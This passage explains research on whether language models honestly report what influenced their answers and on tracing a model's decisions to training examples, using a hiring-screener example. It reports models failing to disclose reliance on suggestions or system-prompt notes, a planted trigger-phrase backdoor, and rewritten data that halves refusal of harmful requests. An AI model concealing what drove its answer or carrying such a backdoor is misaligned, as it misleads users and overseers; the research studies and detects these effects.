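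In CREDIT, a model answers a question and adds a line stating what it relied on. The researchers run the test without the source and rewrite only that line. If the source influenced the answer, they name it and add "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, they write that the model relied on nothing. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

| Model | Before training | After training |
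|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so its improvement came from the labels, not from practice with the format. When trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, the same model scored 0.74 on that reasoning but stayed at 0.50 on the final statement that users see.

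A simple shortcut can explain part of the improvement. A model that adopts a wrong suggestion usually wouldn't have given that answer otherwise, so it could do fairly well by attributing its answer to the user's suggestion whenever they match. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that matched the suggestion, where this shortcut is no better than guessing. Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on these answers.

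The skill carried over only partly to other sources. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.24 for information attached to the question, a type it had not seen in training, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt, where operators put their instructions. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its use of other tools, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. A company that puts its hiring preferences in the system prompt therefore can't count on this training to make its screener disclose them.

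A model's accurate report of what it relied on can still mislead when two sources agree. Suppose a recruiter's remark and a search result point to the same wrong answer, and either alone would have persuaded the model. As with redundant components, removing one at a time doesn't change the answer, so a model that reports relying on neither is correct by this definition. In the researchers' own tests with several sources, the sources conflicted, which avoids this problem.

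## Changing the training data

Suppose the screener's training data included a blog post that advises employers to avoid people with career gaps. An applicant with one gets a "no" and asks whether the answer would have been "yes" if the developer had left the post out. *Data attribution* is the study of how a model's behavior depends on its training examples. The most direct method is *leave-one-out retraining*, in which the developer trains the model again without the post and runs it on the applicant's profile. But the developer can leave out the post in several ways, which may produce different models.

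### Several ways to leave an example out

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a *batch* of examples and computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors on that batch. It then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Seeds fix the starting weights and the order of the examples.

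Imagine 1,001 documents in batches of 10. One pass takes 101 steps, and the last batch has a single document. To train without the post, the developer could:

- Delete it and shuffle again. Even with the same seed, shuffling 1,000 documents usually gives a different order from shuffling 1,001, so nearly every batch changes.
- Delete it from the shuffled list and close the gap. Each later batch then loses one document and gains another, and training takes 100 steps instead of 101.
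- Leave it in place with a weight of zero. Its batch then has nine active documents, and no other batch changes. The developer still has to decide whether to divide that batch's gradient by nine or by ten.
- Put another document in its place.

The differences matter because any change in the random choices can change the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an image network trained 4,000 times in each of several conditions. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to the images all varied, and 0.158 when only the starting weights varied. A developer who fixes the starting weights but reshuffles the data may therefore get as much random variation as one who fixes nothing. Rounding matters less, according to *The FID Lottery* (2026), in which researchers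 retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. They concluded that the variation between ordinary runs comes from the intended random draws, not numerical noise.

### Influence functions

Retraining a model once for every example takes too much computation, so researchers usually estimate each example's effect. Their best-known tool, the *influence function*, comes from the statistician Frank Hampel, who described it in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017, and researchers have since applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

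The method computes how the trained weights would respond if one example counted very slightly less, and extends that response in a straight line until the example counts for nothing:

θ₋ₖ ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹gₖ

Here θ stands for the trained weights, θ₋ₖ for the weights trained without example k, n for the number of examples, gₖ for the gradient of the error on example k, and H for the curvature of the average error.

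A model with a single weight θ illustrates the formula. Its error on each data point z is ½(θ − z)², so the best θ is the average of the data. For the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4. The gradient for the last point is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 moves the average to 4 − 6/5 = 2.8. The true average of the other four is 2.5, so the predicted change is 20% too small. With a hundred points, it would be 1% too small.

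This derivation assumes that training finds a unique best set of weights, which isn't true of neural networks. As *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarizes, Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions, as people compute them in practice, can track the *proximal response* rather than the result of leave-one-out retraining. The proximal response is roughly how the finished weights would shift if training continued from them with the example's importance changed and a penalty for moving far. It describes an adjustment to the finished model, but the applicant asked about a model trained without the post from the start.

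Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the formula approximates the result of tracing an example's effect through a long training run. They also write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". In their view, predictions match single retraining runs poorly partly because one example's effect is tiny compared with the seed's. Suppose leaving out the post lowers the chance that a newly trained screener rejects the applicant from 51% to 50%. The developer would need about 39,000 training runs with the post and as many without it to detect that difference reliably.

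### One particular model

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate two questions that earlier work had conflated. The first, about the training algorithm, is how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without a given example. The second, about a particular model, is how that model would have behaved if its training data had lacked the example.

If the seed is free to vary, no method can fully answer the second question. Let f be the output after retraining and f̂ a prediction of it. The average squared error is

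E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can shrink the first term, but the second depends only on the randomness of training. If half of all seeds lead to a "no", the best possible prediction is a 50% chance of "no", which doesn't determine the answer for any particular seed. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice. Each version of the data then leads to exactly one model, so the variance is zero.

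They remove an example by setting its weight to zero within its original batch. Their method, MAGIC, predicts the result as follows:

1. Train the model with every example at full weight, keeping enough of a record to recover the state at each step.
2. Compute how the output of interest depends on the final weights.
3. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, compute how much each example in the batch affected the output through that step, and how the output depends on the weights just before it.
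4. Add up each example's contributions. The total is the slope of the output with respect to that example's weight.
5. To predict the output without certain examples, subtract their slopes.

The slopes are exact, but the last step is an approximation because it assumes that the output changes in a straight line all the way to removal. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 1 logit for the applicant, and the slope of that lead for the blog post is 0.03. MAGIC predicts a lead of 0.97 logits without the post, so the predicted answer is still "no".

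Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by dropping random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and true losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because the straight line was being used further from the point where it is exact. The tests measured the loss on test examples, so they don't show how often MAGIC would get a close yes-or-no decision right.

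Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by estimating the effects on many outputs from a small number of such computations. MAGIC also requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the slopes only a little. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and this limit is harder to avoid. The developer can modify the recipe, but that produces a different model from the one that rejected the applicant. Or they can start tracking the data's effects after a few hundred steps, which leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

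An applicant may care less about one blog post than about a whole stage of training, such as fine-tuning on a company's past hiring decisions. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a stage by skipping all of its updates and carrying out the others as before. It estimates the result without retraining, by adding up approximate effects of the individual steps. This definition specifies one of several possible counterfactuals, since a developer who had not used the company's past decisions might have fine-tuned the model on something else.

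### One passage in eight pairs of runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single training example directly. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. The four runs with the same seed had bit-for-bit identical weights through step 199. At step 200 of 9,536, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the batch's 256 rows of text in three of the runs and left the fourth, the *twin*, unchanged. After that, all four runs received the same data in the same order.

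The new rows were identical except for a 194-token passage. One passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another described an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington. The third was random keyboard characters. A model and its twin differ in the whole row, so Speck and Shepard isolated a passage's effect by comparing models that had received different passages.

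| | About 50 steps later | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage on the invented story, in nats per token | 0.039 | 0.010 (not significant) |
| Advantage on the true story, in nats per token | 0.044 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Distance between the weights of the invented-story model and its twin | 1.4 | 236.9 |

The advantage is how much better a model predicted a passage if it had trained on that passage. A figure of 0.039 means the model typically gave each token about 4% more probability. The early advantage appeared for all eight seeds, but by the end it was too small to detect. If the original advantage had lasted, the experiment would probably have detected it for the invented story but might have missed it for the true story, where only an effect of about 0.079 or more was likely to show up.

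Meanwhile the weights kept drifting apart. At the end, the distance between a changed model and its twin averaged 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The content made almost no difference, since random characters moved the weights about as far as the stories did. Most of the movement had little effect on behavior. Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how much worse the mixtures predicted text than the models themselves did. For a changed model and its twin, this *loss barrier* was 3% of the barrier between models with different seeds.

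An auditor who measured a document's influence by the distance between weights would therefore report a large effect for a row of gibberish. Comparing only with the twin can also mislead. By the end of training, some models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats, in all eight seeds, on a passage they had never received.

The experiment covered one model size, one position in training and one pair of stories, and it didn't test any decisions. Speck and Shepard preregistered only the barrier and general prediction quality as outcomes, and added the measurements of the passages later.

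### What to change, and what to measure

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues define influence by three choices: the behavior to measure, the change to make to the training example, and the process that turns this change into a new model. They ranked training examples for a simple image classifier with a single best set of weights, so approximation error couldn't explain most of the disagreement between the rankings.

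The ranking of training examples depended heavily on which behavior was measured. Ranking them by their effect on the loss and by their effect on the correct answer's logit put only about 70% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. For example, suppose one document raises a screener's logits for "no" and "yes" by 0.5 each, and another raises "no" by 0.2 and lowers "yes" by 0.2. The first has the larger effect on the logit for "no", but only the second changes the probability of a rejection.

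Removing an example also produced a different ranking from giving it extra weight. The two rankings agreed on 99% of pairs when the extra weight was tiny and on 89% when it was much larger. In a small neural network, they were almost unrelated.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 science questions, including 500 with wrong answers and another 500 with mismatched explanations. They used four attribution methods to look for the bad examples. When the methods measured effects on the answer, they found the wrong answers with average-precision scores of 0.64 to 0.94, where guessing would score 0.10. Measuring effects on the explanation gave scores of only 0.11 to 0.13 on the same task, but worked better for finding the mismatched explanations.

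Another kind of change is to correct or replace an example. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of a model's fine-tuning examples, then deleted them, counted them twice or rewrote their responses. They kept the data in the same order in every run. In one experiment, they selected the examples estimated to have done the most to make a 7-billion-parameter model refuse harmful requests. The original model scored 0.841 on a test of such refusals.

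| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Selected by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples did less harm than deleting random ones, and counting them twice, which should have raised the score, lowered it. Rewriting them cut the score in half. But rewriting random examples also had a large effect, so much of the change came from what the new responses taught the model. For the screener, "What if the recruiter's rejection had not been in the training data?" is a different question from "What if the recruiter had accepted that candidate?", and the change described in the second may have a much larger effect.

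### One seed or many

If every seed and batch is fixed, the question "Would this model have rejected the applicant without the post?" has one answer, but that answer may have little to do with the post's content. Suppose the developer trains the screener with and without the post for each of 100 seeds. Leaving the post out changes a rejection to an acceptance for ten seeds, changes an acceptance to a rejection for ten others, and makes no difference for the other 80. On average, the post has no effect. Yet if the applicant's model used one of the first ten seeds, they would have been accepted without the post.

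Speck and Shepard's gibberish suggests why such a fact may explain very little. If a small disturbance early in training can tip a close decision, thousands of unrelated documents may pass the same test, leaving no reason to single out the post. The developer can check by putting several unrelated documents in the post's place, and by removing other documents instead of the post. If the decision changes about as often in those runs, the post's argument probably wasn't the reason for the rejection.

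The exact answer for one seed is more informative when other seeds agree with it. Li and colleagues planted 500 examples that taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The model did so 81% of the time. When they removed all 500 and retrained with the same seeds, the rate fell to an average of 5% across three seeds. Removing 500 random examples instead left it at 81%. The planted examples therefore caused the behavior under any reasonable reading of the question.

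The same experiment shows why removing one example at a time can miss the examples' combined effect. Removing 22% of the planted examples barely changed the behavior, but removing 75% almost eliminated it. Removing any single example would probably have had no visible effect, just as removing one of two redundant components leaves a network's output unchanged.

An average over seeds is more useful than an answer about a single model to a developer choosing data for the next model, or to an applicant who will apply again after the company retrains. It is also a better test of whether a type of document tends to cause rejections. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that repeating the single-model calculation for many seeds gives this average. However, the average doesn't show what happened in any one model, and it can hide an effect. In a small experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one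 data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs.

A court examining a past rejection needs the answer for the model that made the rejection, and a person who wants their data's effect removed from a deployed model needs the answer for that model. If a second full training run would cost too much, a developer who saved intermediate states may be able to rerun only part of the training. A document has no effect on the weights before the step where it first appears, so the developer can restart from a state saved just before that step. If the blog post first appeared in the last tenth of training, the test takes about a tenth of the computation of a full run.
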